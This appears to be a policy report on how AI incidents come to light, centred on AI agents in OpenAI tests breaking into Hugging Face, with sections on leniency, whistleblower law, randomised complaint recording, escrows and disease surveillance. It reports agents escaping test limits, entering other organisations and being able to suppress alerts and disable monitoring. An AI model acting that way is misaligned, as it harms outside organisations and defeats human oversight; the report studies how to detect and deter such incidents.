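California has used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Bonta cited an October report in which OpenAI revealed that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report, published a month later, on the difficulty of supervising more capable models (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The figure of 80 also came from OpenAI. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing less and counting less is safer.

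OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its new disclosure process. The complaint has some merit. Google, Anthropic and Meta also had models that broke into other organisations, and Google said so publicly only after a newspaper asked. If the developer that disclosed the most detail faces the most serious lawsuit, other developers will have a reason to disclose less.

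The state's own complaint also gives some support to the view that fear of punishment makes companies share less information. In it, the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about and of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A company could have reason to behave this way because it expects a lawsuit or because it has something worse to hide.

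#### The case against immunity

Leniency would have produced very little information about the Hugging Face attack. By the time OpenAI announced its role, the probability of exposure was close to 100 percent, and at that level Kaplow and Shavell's rule allows almost no reduction in the penalty.

Full immunity for prompt disclosure would also have given companies less reason to secure their next tests. If California's account is right, OpenAI saved time and money by testing dangerous models without enough protection, while other organisations bore the risk. Hugging Face would still have had to clean up its servers if OpenAI had been given immunity.

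The table checks OpenAI's conduct against conditions borrowed mainly from aviation.

| Condition for leniency | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| A report soon after the first signs | Not met. A team saw agents reaching the internet about 26 May, and OpenAI went public on 21 July |
| A report before outsiders knew | Not met. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| No deliberate or reckless conduct | Disputed. OpenAI did not intend the attack, but California says it was predictable |
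| Prompt action to stop the cause | Not met. The tests resumed on 7 July, two days after OpenAI opened a security incident |
| A full account | Disputed. OpenAI published two long reports, but California says it withheld other incidents |

A carefully limited safe harbour would therefore not have stopped the lawsuit, but it might have prompted a report in late May, when OpenAI had seen the first warning signs and nobody outside the company had been hurt. The public would have given up little by offering a large penalty discount then, and could have gained a useful warning.

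#### What leniency should leave alone

A developer that meets every condition should still face some of the remedies that California is seeking. A court order to fix a dangerous test environment prevents further harm, so a prompt report is no reason to waive it. Compensation should not be waived either, because the victims did not agree to give it up so that the government could get information. A timely report should reduce only the penalties meant as punishment.

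Under a rule modeled on the FAA's approach, prosecutors could not use the report itself but could still sue on evidence they found elsewhere. If every report went to both the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General, so that neither could suppress it, developers would be giving their reports to the state's chief litigator. The rule would make them much less afraid of doing so.

The dispute is hardest to settle for the incidents behind the figure of 80. Some are probably public already, but outsiders may learn about the rest only if the company discloses them, so leniency could bring out a lot of information. The state is instead using subpoenas to try to get that information from a company that now has strong reasons to say as little as possible.

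California could offer OpenAI and its competitors a limited amnesty. Each developer would have 60 days to hand over a complete list of past incidents, with the logs. The state would then seek no penalties for incidents that harmed nobody outside the company, unless the developer had acted recklessly. The developer would face a concealment penalty based on its turnover for any incident it left out. The Attorney General would have to sign the agreement, since a promise from the Office of Emergency Services would not bind him. Other states and private plaintiffs could still sue, so some developers might refuse. But California would give up little by making the offer, because it can't penalise incidents it never hears about.

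## Protecting employees who report

A safe harbour for developers does not protect an employee whose managers want to conceal an incident. If the incident left no trace outside the company, that employee may be the only person who can report it to the authorities. In 2026, OpenAI executives reportedly rejected a warning from two employees, and the company later fired three safety researchers who had worked with outsiders.

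### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The reporters saw the messages, and the employees told them that OpenAI had added no security measures in response.

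According to The New York Times, OpenAI maintained that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. Other accounts suggest that this was not always so. Independent security researchers told the newspaper that they had found bugs exposing OpenAI staff's internal messages, and that the company had at first disregarded them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in 2022.

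The emails are good evidence that executives knew of the concern, but they don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. In late October OpenAI reported that its new monitors, run on a replay of the events, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees, although the people who built those monitors already knew what had happened. Executives at a large company also hear many warnings, and in hindsight people focus on the ones that came before a disaster.

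The employees had taken their concern to people who wanted to release the models on time. OpenAI introduced a right of appeal to senior leadership in September, but it would not have helped these employees because top executives had themselves rejected the warning. OpenAI also did not tell Congress about the warnings when it wrote to Representative Greg Casar on 31 August, according to a later letter from Casar and 19 other House Democrats, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

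### The three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI cited a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons and did not link the firings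 to METR.

Each of the three gave a different account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
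- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He said that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story about the design of OpenAI's models to the press. They wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies as it investigated. If so, Korbak may have broken a rule that was unclear or did not yet exist when he acted. OpenAI describes the policies as clear, and an outsider would need their dated text to judge.

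The most specific evidence against the three is second-hand. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and they also delete evidence that could have cleared the senders.

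OpenAI had good reason to protect its secrets. In October it disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. A company that fears spies can't let every researcher decide what to tell outsiders. But no one could tell from OpenAI's public statements whether a researcher had leaked designs or had been too frank with an evaluator.

Nobody has proved what the three shared, with whom they shared it, or whether OpenAI would have fired other staff for the same conduct. The House Democrats put these questions to the company and asked for answers by 13 November. They also asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

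Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that the abrupt firings at OpenAI were making their former coworkers afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a measurement of this effect. But it is plausible, because staff who don't know why a colleague lost her job will tend to avoid anything that resembles what she did. Other doctors in Wuhan may have drawn a similar lesson from Li Wenliang's reprimand. Even if all three dismissals were justified, OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside safety organisations, as Korbak and colleagues requested.

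### What the law protects

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason or for none. Whistleblower laws prohibit dismissal for certain disclosures. In 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for stronger protection in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (covered in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

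California's SB 53 partly addresses that complaint by protecting some warnings about danger even if the developer has done nothing illegal. The table compares it with a federal bill and EU law.

| | California, SB 53 | Federal bill | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former staff |
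| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a weakness that could let someone steal the technology | A breach of the AI Act |
| To whom | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or fix the problem | Federal regulators, the US Attorney General, Congress or a manager | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
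| Remedy | Lawsuit, court order and lawyers' fees | Complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit; reinstatement and double back pay | Set by national law, with the burden of proof on the employer |

#### SB 53 in practice

Under SB 53, a qualifying employee who is dismissed has to show only that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The employee can ask a court to intervene before the case ends. Developers may not use contracts to prevent protected disclosures. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the reporter a monthly update, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

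Qualifying for protection is harder. The engineer in the invented example, who found a break-in in the weekend's logs, might not qualify if her job is to run tests and someone else assesses the risks. She would also struggle to show that the break-in was a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, because nothing was copied. She might do better under Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that protects employees in general. It covers reports to a government agency or a manager if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. It is uncertain whether a break-in by an AI agent counts as such a violation.

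The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring reported to people covered by SB 53. To be protected, they would still have had to link the poor monitoring to a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. A violation may be easier to show, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who can point to a commitment in the framework that the developer has broken does not have to predict a catastrophe.

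SB 53 would not protect a disclosure by the three dismissed researchers to METR or Redwood Research, however important its content, because neither organization is on the law's list of recipients. If one of the three had also raised a qualifying concern with a manager, and that concern had contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to give a court the detailed reasons for the firing that it did not give the public.

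The list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, so an employee who uses the office's reporting portal has to rely on the older law. It is safer to also send the report to the Attorney General. The office could tell employees this in a notice on the portal, and lawmakers could add the office to the list.

#### The late amendments

Critics argue that lawmakers removed much of SB 53's whistleblower protection just before passing the bill. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards. Earlier versions of the bill had defined employees to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. In an earlier article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributed the weakening of the law to technology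 industry lobbying.

The first person to notice an incident is often whoever is on call. If a law protects only risk specialists, that person must rely on a specialist to pass on the news. There is still a case for protecting only specialists, because they are less likely to misread an odd log entry and a company can train a small group in how to report safely.

The law sets a demanding burden of proof and bans gagging contracts, so "illusion" is too strong a word for it. But the critics are right about its reach, because an employee who is unsure whether it covers her may not get an answer from a court until she has lost her job.

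#### Federal and EU law

Federal whistleblower laws cover particular subjects. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The Act would rarely cover a warning that an AI agent had escaped from a test, unless the company had misled investors about the escape.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill defines a reportable danger more broadly than California does, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also stop employers from making staff sign away their whistleblower rights or take disputes to private arbitration. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

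The EU's protection is broader. Since 2 August 2026, its 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. They need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can go straight to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted tool that accepts anonymous reports.

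The directive covers breaches of the law, so an employee who reports something alarming but legal is protected only if she had reasonable grounds to think it was a breach. Most leading AI developers also employ their safety staff in the United States. Those employees can send reports to Brussels, but it is doubtful that a European court could reinstate them if they were fired.

#### Contractors and outside evaluators

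SB 53 does not protect employees of METR or of Irregular, the contractor whose tests led to several of the 2026 break-ins, if they report a client. California's general law may stop Irregular from firing an employee for reporting, but the client can still end the contract.

An outside evaluator needs protection as an organisation. The EU directive partly provides this by protecting companies that a whistleblower owns or works for, and by treating the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. American regulators could get a similar result by requiring every testing contract to let the evaluator report incidents to the authorities. A developer that ended such a contract soon after a report would have to explain why.

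Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or limiting its access. They asked the company to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. With such access, METR's staff would be more likely to see an incident first, and the gap in the law would matter more.

### Why anonymity fails in small teams

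Legal remedies come after the damage is done. An employee can win a lawsuit and still spend two years without work in a small industry, which is why many would rather not be identified.

Removing a name from a report often doesn't hide who wrote it. Suppose six people in the invented example could open the weekend's test logs, but only two did so on Monday morning. A report that mentions the old password file must have come from one of those two or from somebody they told. The manager could find both names in the company's access records within minutes. If one of the two had complained about the test before, the manager would need no further evidence to blame that person.

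The regulator's response can also identify the source. If an official calls on Tuesday to ask about the weekend's test, the manager learns that someone reported it, even if the official never mentions the report. Waiting would protect the engineer but leave the problem unfixed.

### Recording some complaints at random

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel proposed a way to protect people who report. The authority asks everyone in a team the same question and adds false complaints to the answers. Some of the people listed as complaining never did, so being listed doesn't prove that a person complained.

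Suppose a regulator asks all 20 members of a testing team whether an AI system has broken its limits without anyone reporting it. Four say yes. For each of the other 16, software then has a 0.1 probability of recording a yes anyway. This adds 1.6 yes answers on average, bringing the average recorded total to 5.6.

The regulator can still work out the true share. If *s* is the share of staff who complained and *r* is the share recorded as complaining, then on average *r* = *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*). Rearranging gives *s* = (*r* − 0.1)/0.9. Here *r* is 5.6/20, or 0.28, so *s* is 0.18/0.9 = 0.2, or four people out of 20.

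The method also weakens a manager's threat to punish anyone who complains. Without random records, staff can avoid punishment by staying silent, but with them, a manager who carried out the threat would also punish loyal employees who hadn't complained. Silence would no longer guarantee safety, so punishing everyone on the list would deter complaints less, and it would also harm the manager more.

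The protection is incomplete, because a manager who got hold of this list and picked a name from it would find a real complainant about 71 percent of the time (4 ÷ 5.6). A higher rate of random records hides people better but makes the estimate less accurate:

| Chance of a random record | Average number recorded | Share of recorded complaints that are real | Typical error in the estimate of four |
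|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 71% | 1.3 people |
| 0.3 | 8.8 | 45% | 2.6 people |
| 0.5 | 12 | 33% | 4 people |

A regulator can reduce the error by combining data from several teams. Across ten teams like this one, with random records at a rate of 0.1, the typical error is about four people in an estimate of 40.

The software may also add nobody by chance, and then every name on the list is real and the protection is gone. At a rate of 0.1, the probability of this is 19 percent (0.9¹⁶). The software can avoid that outcome by always adding a fixed number of names, such as two.

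The regulator should also investigate some randomly chosen teams that have reported nothing. If it investigated only in response to complaints, a manager could infer from a visit that somebody had complained.

The method suits yes-or-no questions. It can't protect the engineer if she has to describe the password file. But a regulator can use the answers to decide which teams' logs to request, and can get the details from those logs.

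### The experiment in Bangladesh

Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues tested this idea with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023). They surveyed workers by telephone about harassment by their supervisors and randomly varied the survey's design. Some workers answered in the ordinary way. The researchers told others that a computer would record a random share of responses as complaints. They also tested whether it helped to build rapport with the worker first, or to leave out information that identified the worker's team.

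The table gives the reporting rates. The rates with random records are calculated from the published increases, after removing the false complaints.

| Type of harassment | Ordinary survey | With random records | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | About 14% | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | About 6% | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | About 7% | 271% |

Neither rapport nor removing team information made a significant difference. The second result is relevant to AI companies because removing identifying details from a form is the protection an organisation is most likely to offer.

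Because the researchers assigned the methods at random, differences between the workers are unlikely to explain the increases. The study can't show that every additional complaint was true. Workers may also have felt freer to exaggerate, though they had little to gain from a false answer. A highly paid engineer with company shares may also respond differently from a garment worker. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that people withhold sensitive information in an ordinary confidential survey, and that they disclose some of it when they can plausibly deny having done so.

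### Information escrows

Some employees would report an incident if they knew they weren't the only ones. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes a method for them. An employee deposits a dated complaint with a trusted third party, which releases it only when a second complaint matches. Until then, neither the employer nor the regulator sees it. Callisto, an American non-profit, has used this approach for reports of sexual assault since 2015, matching those that name the same person.

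For AI incidents, the escrow could match complaints about the same model and test. If the engineer and a colleague each deposited a report about the weekend's break-in, the regulator would receive the two together. Each would have a witness, so the manager would find it harder to dismiss either as a lone troublemaker.

But waiting for a second complaint loses reports. A match is impossible if only one person knows about an incident. Suppose three people know, and each has a 30 percent chance of reporting it openly. The chance that at least one does so is 66 percent. If they were no more willing to use the escrow, the chance of at least two matching complaints would be only 22 percent. To do as well as open reporting, the escrow would have to double each person's chance of reporting to about 60 percent.

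The Bangladeshi study found that victims were often isolated within their teams, which gives some reason for caution here. AI incidents may be better suited to matching, since several people usually have access to the same logs, although only one of them may have read the relevant lines.

An escrow also needs a way to handle urgent complaints that have no match. After seven days, it could ask the employee whether to release the complaint without one, and it should tell anyone who describes an immediate danger to report directly. The escrow should never tell employees whether a match exists before the regulator knows, because a manager could deposit a fake complaint to find out whether anyone else had filed one.

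### Objections to protected reporting

#### False accusations

Easier reporting will bring in more mistaken and malicious complaints, and recording complaints at random deliberately adds false ones. An innocent manager could be investigated because of a randomly generated complaint, so nobody should be penalized on the basis of a recorded complaint alone. Employees should be asked about an event rather than a person, and a complaint should lead only to a check of the evidence. AI developers can do this more easily than most employers, because they can often use logs to confirm or refute an account of what an agent did. When the reporter is named, the law can punish deliberate lies, as the EU directive requires member states to do, without punishing honest mistakes.

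#### Leaks of sensitive details

An employee's report could expose model designs or an unrepaired flaw, and a company may not be able to tell a whistleblower from a spy. These risks are the strongest part of OpenAI's case. They justify controls on what people send and where they send it, but a developer doesn't need to forbid contact with the authorities. Like an automatic alarm, a first report can leave out how the agent got in, as long as it includes the log's location. The regulator can then collect the log through a secure channel. Companies can also agree in advance which people at an outside evaluator may receive sensitive material, which would have removed some of the uncertainty around Korbak's work with METR.

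#### Questions that nobody can answer

A regulator that doesn't know who filed a report can't call for more details, and may waste weeks on something the source could have explained in a minute. For ordinary anonymous reports, a two-way mailbox largely solves this. The employee receives a code and uses it to log in later and answer questions without giving a name. The employee may never log in again, so the first form should ask for whatever an investigator needs to find the evidence.

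With random records, the regulator can't single out the real complainants, but it can ask all 20 members of the team the same follow-up questions. That takes 20 interviews instead of one, but it gives the four who complained a chance to explain what they saw in private, like everyone else. It may also reach a fifth who said nothing the first time.

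## Detecting incidents without the developer's help

Legal protection helps employees who have seen an incident and are willing to report it. When no employee has seen the incident, or none will report it, a regulator needs evidence from outside the developer. Such evidence also makes a concealed incident more likely to be exposed, which gives the developer a stronger reason to report it. Public health agencies look for unreported outbreaks through syndromic surveillance and event-based surveillance, both of which have a mixed record.

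### How syndromic surveillance works

A syndromic system uses counts that somebody already keeps. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) mentions emergency department visits and sales of over-the-counter medicines. The people who produce these figures don't have to recognise an outbreak or decide to report it.

Relabelling a disease doesn't change such counts either. According to U4's *Poor transparency and corruption in disease reporting could precipitate the next pandemic* (2025), a cholera outbreak in India was reported as gastroenteritis. That hid the cholera, but just as many people went to hospital with diarrhoea.

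Setting up a system takes four steps:

1. Choose a data stream that responds quickly to the problem.
2. Estimate its normal level, allowing for weekends, holidays and seasons.
3. Set a threshold above which the system raises an alarm.
4. Send someone to find out what caused each alarm.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles the second and third steps with a set of methods called the Early Aberration Reporting System, or EARS. The simplest method, C1, compares today's count with the past week:

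*C1* = (*Y* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *Y* is today's count, *μ* is the average daily count over the previous seven days, and *σ* is the standard deviation of those seven counts, a measure of how much they vary. The system raises an alarm when *C1* is above 3.

Suppose an emergency department saw 20, 22, 19, 21, 18, 23 and 17 patients with fever and cough over the past seven days. The average is 20 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so the threshold is about 26.5 patients. The alarm would go off today at 27 patients but not at 26.

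C1 can miss a slowly growing outbreak because each day's extra patients soon become part of the baseline. C2 therefore leaves a two-day gap between the baseline week and today, and C3 adds up the excess over three days. Another family of methods, cumulative sum (CUSUM), carries small excesses forward from day to day until their total crosses the threshold. Health officials in Tianjin, China, applied these methods to illness in schools and confirmed an outbreak only after two C3 alarms in a row, according to *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance*.

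### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agency watches 100 data streams, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm each day. The agency will get one false alarm every ten days on average (100 × 0.001 = 0.1 a day), which a small team can easily handle.

Real systems do worse. In *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on simulated English health data. C1 raised a false alarm on about 8 percent of days without an outbreak, and C3 on about 19 percent. The method that England's public health agency used every day did so on about 5 percent, but the agency was monitoring over 12,000 series. If they all behaved like the simulated ones, the agency would get about 560 false alarms a day. Its staff assess the alarms and act on only a small share.

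False alarms are a bigger problem when real events are rare. Suppose each stream has a real event on one day in every 1,000, and the system catches 80 percent of events and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other days. Over 100,000 days of monitoring, summed across all streams, the system will catch 80 of the 100 real events and raise 999 false alarms. Only about 7 percent of its alarms (80 of 1,079) will be real.

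Checking a second stream can help a lot. If investigators respond only when two equally good, independent streams produce alarms at the same time, they will catch 64 of the 100 events and respond to about ten false alarms, so about 86 percent of the alarms they respond to are real. They will also miss 36 events, instead of the 20 they would miss with one stream. Few streams are fully independent, though. For example, a frightening news story can send healthy people to the pharmacy and the doctor on the same day.

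### How well these systems have performed

Syndromic systems have sometimes given useful warning of influenza. *Early detection of influenza outbreaks* compared emergency department data from Washington, DC, with the CDC's reports from a sample of doctors. The hospital data showed outbreaks about two weeks earlier than the doctors' reports in 2002 and 2005. In 2004 both sources showed the outbreak at about the same time, and in 2006 the doctors' reports showed it about two weeks before the data from a children's hospital.

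In the English simulations, the agency's daily method typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the most precise alternative, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms.

For a new disease, the gain may be small. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023) modelled three detection systems in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*. One would have tested hospital emergency patients with severe symptoms for whole families of viruses, which goes further than counting symptoms. It would have found COVID-19 in Wuhan about three days earlier than it was actually discovered, after about 2,300 infections instead of 3,400. Testing the city's wastewater would have found the virus later than doctors did, and testing air travellers would not have helped either.

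They also derived a formula for the average number of infections before detection:

infections before detection ≈ *d* × *R*₀^*g* / *p*

Here *p* is the chance that the system catches any one infected person, *d* is the number it has to catch before it raises the alarm, and *R*₀ is the number of people each patient infects. The delay, *g*, is the number of rounds of infection that pass while the decisive case goes undetected. If *p* is 5 percent, *d* is 3, *R*₀ is 2.5 and *g* is 2, the disease will have infected about 375 people by the time the system raises the alarm. Cutting the delay to one round reduces that to 150. Early detection helps most with diseases that spread unnoticed for a long time. In the model, hospital testing would have found HIV 110 weeks earlier.

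Detection also depends on whom the system tests. In early 2020, an Italian surveillance system for severe respiratory infections flagged over 200 suspected cases of COVID-19, of which three were confirmed, all linked to travel. The first locally acquired case was found on 20 February, when a patient in northern Italy with unusually severe pneumonia tested positive despite no travel history or known contact with a case, according to *Was severe SARS-CoV-2 substantially spreading in Northern Italy before its first detection*. Strictly requiring a travel link for testing would have excluded that patient, much as Wuhan's seafood market rule excluded others.

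#### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate influenza levels from people's searches. It was meant to be faster than the CDC, whose figures took a week or two to appear. But it missed the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–2013 it predicted about twice as many doctor visits for influenza-like illness as the CDC recorded. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

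Lazer and colleagues attributed the errors of Google Flu Trends partly to its method, which had picked out search terms that were merely popular in winter, and partly to Google's repeated changes to its search engine. Media coverage probably also led healthy people to search for influenza. The CDC's figures, though two weeks old, gave a better forecast. A regulator looking for AI incidents should expect similar trouble with any signal that depends on public attention, such as the number of posts complaining about a model.

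### Whether Wuhan's data showed a signal

A team of Chinese and international experts convened by WHO (2021) looked for traces of COVID-19 in Wuhan's records from before the first known cases. Surveillance of severe pneumonia had suggested nothing unusual in the weeks and months before those cases. The team found no clear early sign in the figures for influenza-like illness or in pharmacy sales of fever and cough medicines.

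The study's weakness was its limited access to data. Chinese researchers did the analyses, and the international members reviewed the results and asked for more. They spent 28 days in Wuhan, the first 14 in quarantine. In March 2021, 14 governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, complained that the study came too late and that the experts lacked complete original data and samples.

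Other researchers believed they had found a signal. *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19*, published in October 2020, found significantly more influenza-like illness in 2019 than in the previous five years, with a rapid rise from November to December. But ordinary influenza produces the same symptoms as COVID-19, so telling them apart takes laboratory tests. Chinese researchers later retested 640 throat swabs taken from Wuhan patients with influenza-like illness between October 2019 and January 2020. Nine contained the new virus, all from January.

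The same paper found a peak in Chinese internet searches for "SARS" and "pneumonia" on 31 December. By then the leaked hospital notices were circulating and the city had made its announcement, so the searches probably reflected the news. Health Policy Watch reported on another study, which inferred an outbreak as early as the autumn from satellite pictures of traffic at six Wuhan hospitals and from searches for symptoms. This evidence is even weaker, because hospital traffic can rise for many reasons.

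The December outbreak was probably too small to show up in such data. The hundred or so cases later identified were spread over a city of about 11 million people, at a time of year when thousands had influenza. Zhang Jixian noticed the outbreak because three members of one family had the same strange pneumonia. An observant professional may be better than a statistical threshold at detecting a small number of very unusual events, if the observation can reach someone outside the local chain of command.

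### How event-based surveillance works

Event-based surveillance gathers such observations. ProMED, the service that spread the news from Wuhan on 30 December 2019, began in 1994 as an email list. Doctors, vets and others send in reports, which expert moderators check, comment on and publish. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which Canada set up with WHO in the late 1990s, uses software to search news in several languages, and analysts read the results.

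WHO now runs its own open-source monitoring and sifts the results in stages. In an average month, its staff scanned 60,000 pieces of information, found 1,000 relevant signals, highlighted 40 and identified 35 new events (WHO, 2023). Its European office analysed over 110,000 items in six months and identified 35 new risks and 56 new events (WHO/Europe, 2025). Software does much of the searching, but people still have to judge which reports matter.

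Managers can block this kind of system too. In the years before the pandemic, the Canadian agency in charge of GPHIN began to require senior managers' approval for the network's alerts, and far fewer were issued. GPHIN sent no alert about the outbreak in Wuhan, although its analysts had seen the news and included it in reports within Canada. The country's auditor general criticised the agency for this in 2021. An AI regulator that monitors public sources should therefore let its analysts send alerts without managers' approval.

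Unofficial reports also need checking. *Global public health intelligence* explains that WHO can ask local partners, other UN agencies or its own offices in 147 countries, territories and areas about a signal before it makes a formal request to the government. Someone who has seen a rumour can also check it through EpiCore, a network of volunteer health professionals, by sending a question to members near the place concerned. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* reports that members answered 398 of 622 requests between 2018 and 2022, with yearly median response times between 1.6 and 5.2 hours. Their independence is limited, since *Evaluation of the EpiCore outbreak verification system* found that 61 percent of an earlier group of members worked in government. But the network can ask several people at once, and no single employer controls all the answers.

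### WHO's right to ask

Until 2007, WHO could hear rumours of an outbreak but had no general legal right to an answer from the government concerned. A revised treaty, WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), changed that. It still relies mainly on governments to report their own outbreaks, and gives them 24 hours to do so after assessing a potential international emergency. Two further articles deal with governments that say nothing:

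- Article 9 lets WHO take unofficial reports into account. It must assess them, tell the government what it has heard and try to get confirmation before acting. It may keep its source confidential only where this is "duly justified".
- Article 10 requires WHO to ask the government to verify a report of a potential international emergency. Within 24 hours, the government must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and provide the available information on the event.

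WHO also has some leverage if a government refuses to cooperate. Article 10 originally said that WHO "may" then share what it knows with other countries if the risk is serious enough. The 2024 amendments, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), changed this to "should". They took effect in September 2025, except in the few countries that rejected them. The treaty provides no fines, but a government that stays silent risks having other countries hear about the outbreak from WHO instead of from the government itself.

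#### How often governments answered in time

In 2025 WHO sent governments 255 verification requests, and they answered 61 percent within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, points out that WHO did not disclose what happened to the other 100 or so requests. WHO assessed 472 events that year by all routes and substantiated 396 of them.

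An earlier regional study found almost the same rate. Li and Li (2019), in *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, counted 13 formal requests to countries in the Western Pacific over about ten years, eight of which got a response within 24 hours. The count is low because it excludes the inquiries WHO often made through its country offices. China took two days to respond about Wuhan, which was late by the 24-hour standard.

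The effect of the legal duty is hard to judge. *Rumors of disease in the global village* studied WHO's inquiries from 1997 to 1999, before the duty existed, and found that WHO verified most reports within a few days and important events usually within 48 hours. These figures are not strictly comparable, because they measure the time to verification rather than to a first reply, but they suggest that many governments will answer a direct question even when no law compels them to.

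Answers can be late for reasons other than concealment. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* reports what the national offices that handle WHO's requests said about their work. It found no evidence of intentional non-compliance, though few officials would admit to that. Some said their office could not be reached around the clock, and many needed approval from others, so the people who can hold up a country's own reports can also hold up its answers to WHO.

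### What counts as a symptom of an AI incident

AI incidents can also leave traces that someone other than the developer holds. The table lists the main kinds, with examples from 2026.

| Signal | Who holds it | Could the developer suppress it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security logs of the organisation an agent entered | The victim | Not directly, but it could ask the victim to keep quiet, and an agent could delete the entries | Hugging Face found the attack in its own systems |
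| Odd edits on public websites | The site's owner, and anyone who can read the edit history | Hardly, once others have copies | Agents' posts on the German wiki |
| Use of leaked passwords and keys | The company that issued them | No, though it can hide who used them | Hugging Face had cancelled its stolen credentials before OpenAI asked |
| Cloud and network records | Cloud companies and network operators | Partly, through contracts, or completely if it owns the data centre | Most of the wiki posts came from Microsoft's cloud |
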